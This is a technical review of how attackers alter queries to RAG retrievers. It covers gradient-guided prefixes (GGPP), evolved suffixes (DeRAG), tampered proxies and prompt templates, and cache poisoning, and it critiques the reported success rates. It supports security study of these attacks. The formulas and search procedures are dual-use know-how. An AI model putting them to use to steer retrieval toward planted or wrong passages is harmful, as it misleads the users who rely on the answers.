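# Adversarial query manipulation of dense retrievers and its effect on retrieval-augmented answers

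## How a query selects passages, and who can alter it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages from a collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's internal documents, and gives them to a large language model before it answers a question. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced the method in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The passages are meant to supply facts that the model's training data lack or that have changed since the data were collected. The component that fetches the passages is called the retriever, and the language model is called the generator. A dense retriever converts the question and every passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and returns the passages whose vectors are nearest to the question's.

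In a retrieval-augmented system, the retriever uses the wording of a question to choose passages, and the generator reads the same question along with them. Someone who changes the wording can therefore change which passages are retrieved without altering the collection or either model. In query manipulation, an attacker does this deliberately by adding or replacing a few words, often ones that mean nothing to a reader.

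### One question through the pipeline

Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the documents into passages and runs each one through an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a single vector, called its embedding. The operator does this once and stores the embeddings in an index. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector of the same length, and the system retrieves the k passages with the closest vectors, the top-k. In practice, k is typically between 5 and 20 (Wang and Yu, 2025, *DeRAG*). For the question "Who is the bad guy in Lord of the Rings?", DPR, an early and widely used dense retriever, finds a passage about Sala Baker, the actor who played the villain Sauron. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) takes this example from the DPR paper. The system then puts the question and the top-k passages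 into a prompt, and the generator uses them to write its answer, ideally "Sauron".

"Close" usually means high cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

the inner product divided by the two lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Some retrievers use the plain inner product instead.

A dense retriever encodes queries and passages separately, with two encoders or sometimes a single network for both, and then compares their vectors. Search is fast because the passage vectors are computed in advance. Those vectors are therefore fixed by the time a user asks a question, and only the query vector can vary.

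The encoders learn their geometry from examples. For each training question q there is a passage p⁺ that people have marked as relevant and a sample of other passages p⁻. Writing s for the similarity score, training minimises

−log [ exp s(q, p⁺) / ( exp s(q, p⁺) + Σ exp s(q, p⁻) ) ],

which falls when the relevant passage scores higher and the others score lower. This is contrastive training. It shapes the space around questions like those in the training set, and it gives no direct instruction about where a question with five stray word fragments at its end should land. An encoder that has never gone through this training still produces vectors, and it is possible to run a retriever on them. Wang and Yu did so: their dense retriever was plain BERT, a general-purpose language model. An attack that works there has not yet shown that it works on a retriever trained for the job.

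### Keyword matching and rerankers

The older alternative to dense retrieval is BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more, and the formula corrects for the passage's length. BM25 fails on the Lord of the Rings question because the passage has "villain" where the question has "bad guy". It does better than DPR on the question of who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones, because it matches the rare name and DPR misses it. Zhao and colleagues also note that dense retrievers can do worse than BM25 on subject areas for which they had no training data. BM25 is still open to query manipulation, because it is designed to rank a passage higher when the query contains that passage's rarest words.

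Many systems add a reranker after the retriever. A reranker processes the query and one passage together, so it can account for how particular words in one bear on words in the other. This makes it more accurate than comparing two separately computed vectors, but far too slow to run over a whole collection, so it only reorders a short list of candidates. Attacks on the two stages differ enough that *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats them as separate problems. An altered query that gets the target passage through the retriever can still fail at the reranker, which processes the words that moved the query's vector together with the passage itself. A success rate measured only at the retriever is therefore little evidence of how well an attack works on a system that reranks.

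### What an altered query has to achieve

Call the passage that the attacker wants retrieved the target passage. It enters the top-k when the altered query lies closer to it than to the passage that would otherwise take the k-th place. Wang and Yu write this as a loss. Let q′ be the altered query, t the target, and τₖ(q′) the k-th largest similarity between q′ and any passage in the collection. Then

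L = max { 0, τₖ(q′) − cos(q′, t) },

and L reaches zero exactly when the target ranks k-th or better.

The threshold τₖ also depends on the altered query, which makes the task harder than it looks. For example, suppose that k = 2 and the vectors lie in a flat plane, with the query at 0°, the right passage, A, at 10°, two others, B and C, at 20° and 35°, and the target at 60°. The top two are A and B. Turning the query to 28° raises its similarity to the target from 0.50 to 0.85, but it also raises the threshold from 0.94 to 0.99, because the query now lies between B and C. The target enters the top two only after a larger turn, for instance to 45°, where it ranks second behind C.

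At 28°, however, A has already dropped out. Pushing out the right passage (displacement) is different from bringing in a chosen one (promotion). A query can drift away from the right passage in many directions, but comparatively few of them end near a particular target. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, require their attack to do both, and they attribute its difficulty to the added requirement that a specified passage be retrieved. Displacement is enough for an attacker who only wants a bad answer, but one who wants a particular answer needs promotion. Promotion can occur without displacement, as when the target is in tenth place and the right passage is still in first. Wang and Yu's stopping rule seems meant to require both, although the printed formula uses the original query's vector where one would expect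 the right passage's. Their loss and reported success rates measure only promotion.

Reaching the top ten is also harder in a larger collection. Ten passages are one percent of a 1,000-passage collection, but only about one millionth of MS MARCO, a standard collection of web text with 8.8 million passages. Wang and Yu used samples of 1,000 documents. On their MS MARCO sample, a baseline that tried random five-token endings (a token is a word or word fragment) put the target in the top ten for 76 percent of queries. On three other samples of the same size, it did so for roughly 12 to 15 percent. They suspect that the MS MARCO sample was highly redundant. A high success rate on a small collection means little without a random baseline for comparison.

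### Who alters the query, and why

The user can alter a query by typing, and so can anything between the user and the retriever. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a compromised browser or app plugin, a reverse proxy (a server that relays requests), and middleware that logs or rewrites requests. The attacker in that paper appends the same short text to every question, without the user's cooperation and without knowing the question in advance.

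A less intrusive route is the shared prompt template, a block of ready-made instructions that people copy from GitHub or Reddit and put around their own questions. *AIP* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) studies templates that read naturally and work well for most questions but steer questions about one chosen topic towards the attacker's documents. A third kind of intermediary is the language model itself. In agentic RAG, the model plans its own searches and writes the queries, and what it has already read may shape their wording.

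Users can also change a query's vector by accident, for example by making a typo. An attacker can wait for such accidents. *EmoRAG* (2025) describes false passages, planted in the collection, that are retrieved when ordinary users happen to type a matching emoticon.

Chaturvedi and colleagues object that attackers rarely control what a user types. Motive is a stronger objection, because a user who corrupts their own query gets a worse answer and harms nobody else. This seems right for a person using a question-answering system alone, and it means that many demonstrations of altered queries show a weakness in the retriever rather than a plausible attack.

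It fails where the writer of the query and the victim are different people. The compromised proxy is one such case, but not an entirely convincing one, because a proxy that relays the question usually relays the answer too and could just rewrite it. An attacker who controls the proxy would naturally target the query only if the proxy handles just outgoing text, or if the attacker wants the answer to come from the genuine system with its genuine citations. The template is a better case, since its author sees neither the questions nor the answers and has no other way to influence the result. Another is a system that judges material submitted to it. *EmoRAG* gives the example of code submitted for a security assessment with emoticons in its comments. The attacker writes the query, and the person harmed is whoever relies on the assessment.

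The objection still partly applies to the proxy and template attacks, because each requires the attacker to plant passages in the collection as well as alter the query.

The objection also fails when the user wants something that the operator would withhold. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, took a standard set of 520 harmful requests, added a matching harmful passage for each to Wikipedia, and ran the requests through six retrievers. The matching passage ranked first for 16 percent of requests with DPR and 61 percent with LLM2Vec, a newer retriever built on a large language model. It ranked in the top five for 34 and 82 percent, respectively. Generators with safety training then produced harmful responses more often when such passages were in the prompt, so a user who wants harmful content gains from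 retrieving them. However, the requests were in ordinary words, and a language model had written the passages to fit them, which may have made the matches easier. If plain requests work this well, altered ones matter mainly where the operator has added a filter.

### Query-side attacks among the others

Few studies of attacks on RAG examine altered queries. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the path from source documents to final response into six stages and sort attacks by where the attacker first acts. Of the 64 attack papers they selected, 42 describe poisoning the collection before retrieval, 5 interfering with retrieval itself, 1 exploiting the retrieved text inside the prompt, and 16 extracting protected content from the collection. Only 3 of the 5 retrieval attacks change the query: Hu and colleagues' prefix attack, one on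 image queries, and one that draws programming assistants towards chosen code. The other 2 tamper with the retriever.

Those counts are somewhat low. Xu and colleagues assign each paper to only one category, so the proxy attack and the template attack both fall under poisoning, and they leave out attacks that work through the prompt alone. Wang and Yu's paper is not among the five. The 64 papers also belong to a set of 132 works of all kinds that experts chose from 552 that met the criteria, so the proportions only roughly describe the field.

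Still, the imbalance is probably real. One reason is that a planted passage stays in place and can affect many users, while an altered query affects one request unless something keeps altering later ones. Another is that research on adversarial retrieval grew partly out of search-engine spam, where the attacker owns a web page and wants it to rank higher. Liu and colleagues accordingly define adversarial robustness as stability when someone alters documents, and their definition does not mention altered queries. Hostile users are also a standard assumption in this literature. In 16 papers on extraction, the attacker is the person who sends the query and wants to obtain the content of the collection.

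### Access and measures

Attacks differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the similarity score. Hu and colleagues work this way. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, but black-box attacks can assume very different levels of access. Wang and Yu use no gradients, but after every trial their search uses the exact similarity between the query and the passages, which a person at a chat window cannot see. Wang and colleagues assume less access. In their setting, a third party may host both the retriever and the generator, and the attacker cannot access the parameters of either.

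Studies measure effects on both retrieval and answers. For retrieval, Success@k is the share of attacked queries for which the target passage enters the top-k. Recall@k is the fraction of a query's relevant passages that appear in the top-k, averaged over queries. Success@k therefore rises when attacks promote the target passage, and Recall@k falls when they displace relevant passages. Zhao and colleagues warn that some studies use the name Recall@k for a more lenient measure, the share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the top-k. If a query has four relevant passages and only one is in the top-k, it scores 0.25 on the strict definition and 1 on the lenient one.

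Exact match requires the generated answer to equal the reference answer, while Match only requires the generated answer to contain it. Attack papers often use the containment test to check for the wrong answer instead. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the attacker's string appears in the response. In their example, the attacker wants the response to name "Michael Bay" as the director of Inception, and a response that mentioned Bay only to rule him out would also count as a success.

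An attack that changes which passages the retriever returns may not change the answer. Mu and colleagues describe two conditions for planted passages, which also hold for any other target passage. The passage must reach the top-k, and once in the prompt it must mislead the generator strongly enough to override what the model learned in training. An existing passage on an unrelated subject may contain nothing that looks like an answer to the question. The right passage may also still be in the prompt, ranked a few places higher.

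Wang and Yu tested altered queries on 500 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. The altered queries brought an unrelated passage into the top ten 99.8 percent of the time (Success@10). The generator still answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, with exact match falling from 0.782 to 0.666.

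## Using gradients to find a prefix that retrieves a chosen passage

Many encoders turn a question into a vector by computing a vector for each token and averaging them, so anyone who can add tokens can move the average. Suppose a question has five tokens whose two-dimensional vectors average (1, 0). The right passage has the vector (0.95, 0.31) and the target passage has (0.6, 0.8). The question's cosine similarity is 0.95 to the right passage and 0.60 to the target.

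The attacker adds two tokens whose vectors average (0.2, 0.98), which brings the average of all seven tokens to (0.77, 0.28). The similarity to the target rises to 0.84, but the similarity to the right passage also rises, to 1.00, because the right passage's vector lies between those of the original query and the target. With five such added tokens, the average becomes (0.60, 0.49), and the similarity to the target is 0.97, compared with 0.93 for the right passage.

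Added tokens shift a longer question less. If the question had ten tokens instead of five, the same five additions would leave the right passage ahead, 0.99 to 0.87. The direction of the added tokens also matters. Those in the example point well past the target. Five tokens whose average was exactly the target's vector would leave the right passage ahead, 0.99 to 0.89, and the attacker would need ten of them to reverse the order. Copying content from the target into the question therefore helps, but an attacker who can add only a few tokens does better to choose them for their effect on the average vector.

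Real encoders are contextual, so the vector for each token depends on the tokens around it. In a GPT-type language model, it depends on all the tokens before it. A few words in front of the question therefore add their own vectors to the average and change the vector of every token in the question. An attacker can't predict the result with a simple sum, but one who has the model's weights can compute how it would respond to small changes.

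### The search for a prefix

Gradient Guided Prompt Perturbation (GGPP), a 2024 attack by Hu and colleagues, uses gradients to find a short prefix of five or ten tokens that makes the retriever return a chosen passage when placed in front of a question. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, the question, and the text of both the correct passage and the target passage. Each new question requires a new search for a prefix, so an intermediary using GGPP on live traffic would have to run that search while the user waited.

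The search tries to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. Writing q′ for the vector of the prefixed question, t for the target's vector and p for the right passage's, one version of the loss is

L = 1 − cos(t, q′) + λ · cos(p, q′).

The loss falls as the question moves closer to the target or away from the right passage, and λ sets the weight of the second effect. With λ = 1, the default, the loss is below 1 exactly when the question is more similar to the target than to the right passage. In the plane example, the loss is 1.35 for the unaltered question, 1.16 after two added tokens and 0.96 after five.

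Hu and colleagues used this version for only one of their four encoders. For the others they replaced the cosines with mean squared error, the average squared difference between the coordinates of two vectors, and passed it through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ):

L = σ(MSE(t, q′)) + λ · [1 − σ(MSE(p, q′))].

The two aims are the same, but mean squared error depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. σ is also nearly flat for large values, so the gradient does little to guide the search when the target starts far away.

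Both versions of the loss involve only two passages, so the target can overtake the right passage while ten others still rank above it. GGPP therefore checks the ranking separately and stops when the target is in the top-k and the right passage is out of it. The attacker can compute the loss without knowing the whole collection, which Hu and colleagues argue makes the attack practical, but the stopping rule requires either the collection or a view of the search results.

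There are too many possible prefixes to try them all. Mistral-7B, one of the encoders in the study, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²² five-token prefixes. GGPP narrows the search by starting from words in the target passage. It masks the words one at a time, re-encodes the passage each time, and measures how far the passage's vector has moved. The words that move the vector most when masked become the starting prefix.

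For each position in the prefix, the attacker computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to e, the current token's input embedding. Replacing that token with one whose embedding is v should lower the loss by roughly −(v − e) · g. *GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in a related attack. For example, if e = (0.2, 0.1) and g = (0.5, −1), a candidate at (0, 0.6) should lower the loss by about 0.6, while one at (0.7, 0.3) should raise it by about 0.05. The attacker can score the entire vocabulary this way without running the encoder once per token.

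The estimate is reliable only for small steps, and replacing a token is a large step. The attacker therefore uses the estimate to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the resulting prefixes through the encoder and keeps the one with the lowest loss. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes this procedure under its usual name, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Other researchers had developed it to make chatbots ignore their safety training. In GGPP, the search can change several positions at once, drawing the new tokens at random from each position's shortlist.

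### Results on four small collections

Hu and colleagues took the first 1,000 entries from each of four sources: film professionals from IMDB, basketball players and books from Wikidata, and Nobel laureates from an open-data site. They used a fixed template to turn each entry into a passage and a question. For example, a question about Fred Astaire's professions also gives the years of his birth and death, and the IMDB passages all follow one sentence pattern. Such passages differ mainly in names, dates and a few facts, which is unusual for a search collection.

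Three of the encoders, GPT-J-6B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, were general language models not trained for retrieval. The researchers averaged each model's last-layer vectors to get an embedding. The fourth, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, was a text-embedding model that Salesforce had trained for retrieval. Before the attack, the researchers measured how often each encoder placed the right passage in the top ten, and they attacked only the questions for which it did. Each table cell gives, in percent, that initial hit rate, then the share of attacked questions for which the target passage ranked first, then the share for which it ranked in the top ten.

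| Encoder and prefix length | IMDB | Basketball players | Books | Nobel winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B, 5 tokens | 51.5 / 68.4 / 88.6 | 76.1 / 31.3 / 59.6 | 81.7 / 43.3 / 63.8 | 72.8 / 60.2 / 77.9 |
| Mistral-7B, 5 tokens | 81.6 / 30.6 / 41.6 | 82.7 / 11.3 / 29.6 | 90.1 / 38.1 / 58.8 | 93.8 / 28.8 / 50.0 |
| Qwen-7B, 5 tokens | 75.5 / 29.8 / 45.7 | 77.9 / 25.5 / 52.6 | 80.4 / 25.3 / 61.8 | 72.2 / 29.6 / 65.0 |
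| SFR-Embedding-Mistral, 10 tokens | 100 / 22.5 / 22.5 | 100 / 28.5 / 28.9 | 96.9 / 18.7 / 19.8 | 100 / 71.6 / 71.6 |

The highest figure, 88.6 percent on IMDB, is for an encoder that failed to retrieve the right passage for nearly half of the questions before any attack. Not every question that passed the filter retrieved the right passage either. In the printed IMDB example, which uses Mistral-7B, the Fred Astaire question retrieved a passage about Randolph Scott, another actor who died in 1987, and the attack replaced it with another wrong passage.

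On IMDB and on basketball players, the worse an encoder was at retrieval, the more often the attack got the target into its top ten. The pattern nearly holds for books. Hu and colleagues attribute the differences among the general language models to GPT-J-6B's smaller number of parameters and Qwen-7B's larger vocabulary, which gives the search more tokens to choose from. But GPT-J-6B is only slightly smaller than the others, and poor retrieval seems at least as good an explanation. If an encoder places these similar passages close together, ordinary questions will often retrieve the wrong one, and a prefix will only have to move a question's embedding slightly to retrieve a chosen one.

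SFR-Embedding-Mistral does not quite fit this pattern. On three question sets, the attack put the chosen passage in the top ten for only 20 to 29 percent of questions, even though the prefix was twice as long as for the other encoders. On Nobel winners it succeeded for 71.6 percent, so training for retrieval evidently did not make this encoder safe. The comparison with the other encoders is only approximate, because the loss was different too.

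This encoder's top-one and top-ten rates are almost identical, so when the attack got the target into the top ten, the target usually came first. The researchers suspect that the encoder's vectors are highly sensitive to context, which would make it hard to get a passage into the top ten without also making it first. Another possibility is that a trained retriever relies heavily on names. A prefix that contained enough of the target's name would then put its passage first, and other prefixes would have little effect. The published results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

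### What the gradient contributes

For comparison, Hu and colleagues adapted two general methods for attacking language models, GCG and the older universal adversarial triggers. With Mistral-7B as the encoder, neither method got the target passage into the top ten for more than 7.3 percent of the questions in any set, while GGPP did so for 29.6 to 58.8 percent. GCG also uses gradients, so gradients alone cannot explain the gap.

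GGPP differs from the adapted GCG in its starting prefix and in a loss term, weighted by λ, that pushes the question away from the right passage. A test on IMDB with Mistral-7B suggests that this push contributes little to promoting the target. Lowering λ to 0.1 almost removes the push, yet top-ten success was 43.2 percent, against 41.6 percent at the default of 1. Success peaked at 51.5 percent with λ = 0.5 and fell to 20.7 percent with λ = 2, so too strong a push hinders promotion. GCG reached 7.0 percent under the same conditions, so most of GGPP's advantage probably came from starting with the target's own words.

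The prefixes in the printed examples also contain words that identify the target. For a question about the Nobel laureate Richard R. Ernst, the final prefix is little more than the full name of another chemistry laureate, the subject of the target passage. In two examples from the books set, the prefix contains recognisable pieces of the target's title. A search system given two people's names in one query can reasonably return passages about both, but it should still return the passage about the person in the question. A GGPP prefix counts as finished only when that passage is no longer retrieved, but the success rates in the table measure only where the target ranked. A target that reached the top ten because the query contained its name is weak evidence of a flaw peculiar to dense retrieval, since BM25 would rank it highly for the same reason.

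The paper doesn't report scores for the starting prefix before any gradient step or for the bare name or title of the target, two simple controls that would have helped. Its direct evidence for the starting prefix is a plot for one Nobel question, in which the distance to the target falls faster with the prefix than without it. It also doesn't include random prefixes, which Wang and Yu showed can succeed surprisingly often in a small collection. When they reran GGPP on plain BERT and the same small samples, it got the target into the top ten for 46 to 55 percent of queries on the three sets where random endings had done so for only 12 to 15 percent. This is some evidence that the method does more than disturb the query, but it needs caution because on one set the top-20 rate is lower than the top-10 rate, which is impossible if both describe the same runs.

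There is even less evidence for GGPP's effect on answers. The abstract claims a high success rate in steering retrieval-augmented models to "targeted wrong answers", but the main tables measure only retrieval, and the paper's other main results are about detecting a prefix from the model's internal activity. An appendix measures wrong answers to questions about the occupations of 300 celebrities, but the language model answers these without any retrieved passages. The prefix therefore acts on the generator directly, which is a different attack. The paper gives examples of the complete path from prefix to wrong passage to wrong answer, but doesn't report how often it succeeds.

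That gap matters because the target passages are true statements about somebody else. If a user asks which honours Doug Atkins received and the system retrieves a passage about George Munroe's Rhodes Scholarship, a generator that takes the names into account should ignore the passage.

### Gradient attacks on trained embedding models

No study published up to October 2026 appears to have repeated GGPP's central test on retrievers in current use. That test uses the encoder's gradients to make an existing question retrieve a chosen passage. Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to April 2026, still use GGPP as their representative example of an attack during retrieval. *RAG-Pull* (Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli, 2025) also alters queries, by inserting hidden characters, but it is a black-box attack. GGPP's percentages are best read as results for four encoders from 2024 or earlier.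 Some related attacks use gradients against encoders trained to compare texts, and their results give a partial idea of what a new test might find.

The attack with the most similar method targets semantic caches, which store earlier questions with their answers. When a new question's vector is similar enough to a stored one, the system returns the old answer without running the language model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, use GCG to find a suffix that brings a malicious prompt's vector close to that of an innocent question. They then submit the prompt with the suffix, so that the system stores it with its response. If the attack works, a user who later asks the innocent question receives the response to the malicious prompt.

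They tested the attack on small versions of four widely used embedding models, MiniLM, GTE, E5 and BGE, with 50 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. When the attacker optimised the suffix on the same model as the cache, between 92.1 and 94.0 percent of innocent questions returned the planted entry. When the two models differed, the rate ranged from 49.8 to 86.9 percent, with the highest for the pair E5 and BGE. *LaCache* (2026), a study of defences for such caches, reuses the method with 20-token suffixes and includes the larger BGE model, so the technique does not depend on a single group's code.

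These rates show that training an encoder to compare meanings does not prevent an attacker from moving a text close to another text of their choice. The rates do not transfer directly to passage retrieval, because a cached entry only has to exceed a fixed similarity threshold, while a passage has to score higher than every other passage in a collection that may hold millions. In the cache attack, the attacker also tries to match another short question, which may be easier to imitate than a paragraph, and alters the stored text rather than the victim's question.

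Tang and colleagues do alter the user's question, and they test retrievers that people actually use: Contriever, BGE and mxbai. But they aim at displacement. Their attack replaces words in the question so that the passages retrieved for the original wording drop down the ranking, and it does not matter what replaces them. Ranks are awkward for a gradient method, because they change in jumps and do not respond at all to a small movement of the query. The researchers therefore approximate a passage's rank by

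r ≈ 1 + Σ σ((sⱼ − s) / τ),

where s is the passage's similarity to the query, the sum runs over the other passages near the top of the ranking, and sⱼ is the similarity of each. A competitor that is clearly ahead adds almost 1 and one that is clearly behind adds almost 0. The constant τ controls how sharply the value changes between the two. Unlike GGPP's loss, this one includes the competition, and someone who wanted to promote a passage could use the same approximation to raise its rank.

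The attack targeted a form of RAG that also builds a graph of facts from the documents and uses it to gather further evidence. With LLaMA3-8B as the generator, the gradient attack cut the average answer score over three sets of questions and three retrievers from 30.8 to 14.7. A version that saw only rankings cut it to 19.8. The difference somewhat overstates the value of gradients, because the gradient version could choose replacements from the whole vocabulary while the other could use only synonyms. Replacements that aren't synonyms can also change a question's meaning, even though each edit had to keep the new question's vector similar to the original's, so some of the lost accuracy may come from asking a different question.

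Gradient methods are more common in attacks where the attacker writes a passage and leaves the query unchanged. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) applies one to current models, including BGE-M3 and Qwen3, by optimising planted 50-token documents to match groups of queries. Susceptibility varied substantially between retrievers. An attacker has more tokens to optimise in a passage than in a five-token prefix and can prepare the passage in advance, so these results are weak evidence of how far a short prefix can move a question's embedding.

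The closest evidence to promotion on recent encoders comes from *The TellTail of Embeddings* by Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), who try to identify which embedding model a hidden system uses. For each candidate model, they optimise query suffixes to make that model retrieve passages on a chosen topic, then send the queries to the system. If the answer indicates that all the retrieved text is about the topic, the candidate is probably the right one. In a test with 53 retrievers, 19 of which the attacker could access, the method gave the correct verdict in 92.5 percent of cases using only the generated answers. The correct verdict for the other 34 was "unknown", so the score depends as much on suffixes failing on the wrong model as on their working on the right one.

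A topic is a broader target than a single passage, and an attacker who only wants to identify a model can choose any question. Even so, the result weakens a common objection to attacks like GGPP, that an outsider would not know which encoder to optimise against. Garra and colleagues found that suffixes made for one model transfer poorly to others, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that about half or more of theirs worked across models, perhaps because a similarity threshold is easier to meet than a full set of results on one topic. Where transfer is poor, the attacker has to know the model, but if they can identify it from its answers and its weights are public, they can download a copy and use it to compute the gradients.

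## Steering retrieval without access to the retriever's internals

An attacker without the encoder's weights can't compute gradients, but can still influence what the retriever returns. The attacker can try many altered queries and keep those that move the target passage up the ranking, or ask for the passage in plain language.

Wang and Yu's attack, DeRAG, takes the first route. It adds up to five tokens to the end of a question and improves them using differential evolution, a general gradient-free search method from the 1990s. BehnamGhader and colleagues study the second route using requests for harmful material.

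### Evolving a suffix

DeRAG starts with a population of random suffixes and computes a hinge loss for each. The loss is the amount by which the target's similarity to the query falls short of the k-th highest similarity in the collection, and it is zero once the target is in the top k. If the tenth-highest similarity is 0.82 and the target's is 0.75, the loss for k = 10 is 0.07.

The search then tries to replace each suffix with a better one. It begins by picking three other suffixes, a, b and c, and combining the embeddings of their tokens position by position:

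m = a + F · (b − c).

This step is called mutation, and F is a constant, typically between 0.5 and 1. With F = 0.5 and two-dimensional embeddings a = (0.2, 0.5), b = (0.6, 0.1) and c = (0.2, 0.3), the result is (0.4, 0.4). Probably no token has exactly that embedding, so the search uses the token in the vocabulary whose embedding is nearest.

Crossover then mixes the mutated suffix with the old one it may replace. Each position takes the mutated token with a fixed probability and otherwise keeps the old token, and at least one position always changes. Selection keeps whichever of the mixed and old suffixes has the lower loss, so the lowest loss in the population never increases.

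Mutation uses differences between suffixes, so the search makes large jumps while the population is varied and smaller ones as it converges. That helps when nearby points have similar losses, but tokens with similar embeddings can affect a query's vector quite differently. Wang and Yu don't compare their mutation step with one that picks new tokens at random, so it is unclear how much using these differences helps.

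The search stops when a suffix succeeds or when the lowest loss hasn't improved for a set number of generations. One version of DeRAG always uses a five-token suffix. Another starts with one token and adds another whenever the search stalls, which takes more trials but gives shorter suffixes.

The choice of loss matters a great deal. Wang and Yu compared the hinge loss with one that only rewards similarity to the target, using targets that started in 100th place and five-token suffixes. The hinge loss brought the target to first place for 23 to 31 percent of queries, depending on the collection, while the similarity loss did so for 1 to 7 percent. Yet the similarity loss brought the query closer to the target, by 0.04 to 0.07 on average. With the hinge loss, the average similarity changed by less than 0.03, and on three of the four collections it fell. (The printed formula for this change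 uses the suffix's vector where the description implies the original query's.)

A target can rise in the ranking while the query moves away from it, as long as its competitors' similarity to the query falls more. If a suffix lowers the target's similarity from 0.75 to 0.74 and the tenth-highest similarity from 0.82 to 0.73, the target enters the top ten. Wang and Yu interpret the small changes in similarity as a sign that their suffixes barely alter the query's meaning. That doesn't follow, because they measure the query's distance from the target, not from its original wording, and a query can move far from its original wording and still end up as far from the target as it began.

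### What the search has to see

Every trial requires both of the similarities in the loss, and a chat system that returns only answers reveals neither. A search page that lists ten passages without scores isn't enough either, because the target is missing from the list whether it ranks 11th or 900th. The attacker couldn't tell which failed suffixes came closer, so they would be trying suffixes at random until one succeeded.

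The search is more realistic if the operator uses a commercial embedding model that anyone can call. The attacker can then embed the altered query, the target and the passages the system displays, and calculate the similarities without seeing the model's weights. This is still much more access than a chat window gives. *RIPRAG* (2025), which is about planted passages, classes attacks that use the retriever's scores as white-box and reserves "truly black-box" for those that use only the system's outputs.

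A stand-in model can partly make up for missing scores. *SentAttack* (2026) trains one on the rankings that the real system returns, and *The Silent Saboteur* (2025) trains one on the returned passages alone. The second method succeeded more than 40 percent of the time in a test with 50 random queries against systems that combined BM25 with a dense model. But both methods alter documents, and neither shows that a query suffix evolved on a stand-in would work on the real system. Garra and colleagues found that query suffixes transfer poorly between encoders, but their encoders had not been trained to imitate one another, so suffixes evolved on a stand-in might transfer better.

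The number of trials is another obstacle. DeRAG averaged between about 1,000 and 3,400 steps per query on three of the four collections. Wang and Yu point out that this is only dozens or hundreds of generations, but each generation tests a new version of every suffix in the population. The step count is therefore probably closer to the number of altered queries an attacker would have to score.

A variant of the search that chooses its tokens from a restricted list needed 40 to 51 seconds per query, so an intermediary running it on live traffic would delay each user by about that long.

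### DeRAG against gradients and chance

Wang and Yu sampled 1,000 documents and 100 queries from each of four collections: SciFact (scientific claims), FiQA (financial questions), FEVER (general factual claims) and MS MARCO. For each query they chose an irrelevant passage as the target, at random or because its topic was similar. They compared DeRAG with GGPP, the gradient-based prefix attack, and with random suffixes. GGPP, the random suffixes and the fixed-length version of DeRAG all used five tokens. Each cell gives the percentage of queries for which the target ranked first, then the percentage for which it entered the top ten.

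| Method | SciFact | FiQA | FEVER | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeRAG, growing suffix | 19.8 / 57.3 | 12.6 / 52.0 | 18.5 / 51.5 | 57.0 / 100 |
| DeRAG, fixed length | 10.4 / 46.9 | 6.3 / 42.9 | 12.2 / 51.5 | 66.0 / 97.0 |
| GGPP | 14.6 / 45.8 | 10.5 / 48.0 | 12.2 / 54.5 | 83.0 / 100 |
| Random suffix | 0.0 / 11.5 | 1.1 / 12.2 | 1.0 / 15.2 | 34.0 / 76.0 |

The paper's figures contradict its claim that the growing suffix has the highest success rate on every collection. On MS MARCO, GGPP put the target first for 83 percent of queries, compared with 57 percent for the growing suffix. On FEVER, GGPP also leads by three points in placing the target in the top ten.

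The abstract calls DeRAG "competitive", which seems about right. Most of the differences between the two methods could be due to chance, since each collection contributed only about 100 queries. Even the 11.5-point gap on SciFact is about 1.6 standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent. GGPP's lead on MS MARCO is the only gap in the table that is clearly larger than that. DeRAG's largest lead is for the top twenty on FEVER, where it succeeded for 64.3 percent of queries and GGPP for 40.8 percent, though GGPP's figure is suspect because it is lower than its top-ten rate. On SciFact the top-twenty rates were 73.9 percent for DeRAG and 56.5 percent for GGPP.

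It is still surprising that a search without gradients does about as well as one with them. The difference in loss may explain part of this. GGPP's loss includes only the target and the correct passage, while DeRAG's also includes competing passages, and the test with targets ranked 100th shows how much the choice of loss can matter. Measuring what gradients contribute would require testing both methods with the same loss.

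The growing suffix is also short, averaging 2.3 to 2.8 tokens on the three harder collections, though these averages probably leave out failed attacks. On FiQA, at least 45 percent of attacks failed at every cutoff. If those attacks used all five tokens, including them would make the average at least 2.8, above the reported 2.63, even if every successful suffix had only one token.

Wang and Yu tested position as well as length, and conclude that trying different positions is worthwhile. In a separate test with first place as the goal, a prefix or a suffix alone succeeded for 26 to 31 of 100 queries, and at least one of the two succeeded for 36 to 45. Some or all of that gain could come from having two attempts, and they don't report how often running the suffix search twice succeeds.

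A more serious problem is that the encoder is too easily disturbed to be a good test of an attack. Random suffixes put the target in the top ten for 12 to 76 percent of queries, depending on the collection, while a passage picked at random has a one percent chance of being there. Wang and Yu used plain BERT, which had not been trained to rank passages, and took the vector it computes for a marker at the start of the text. The similarity-loss test suggests that such vectors are close together, since a rise of 0.04 to 0.07 in similarity lifted the target by 59 to 78 places on average.

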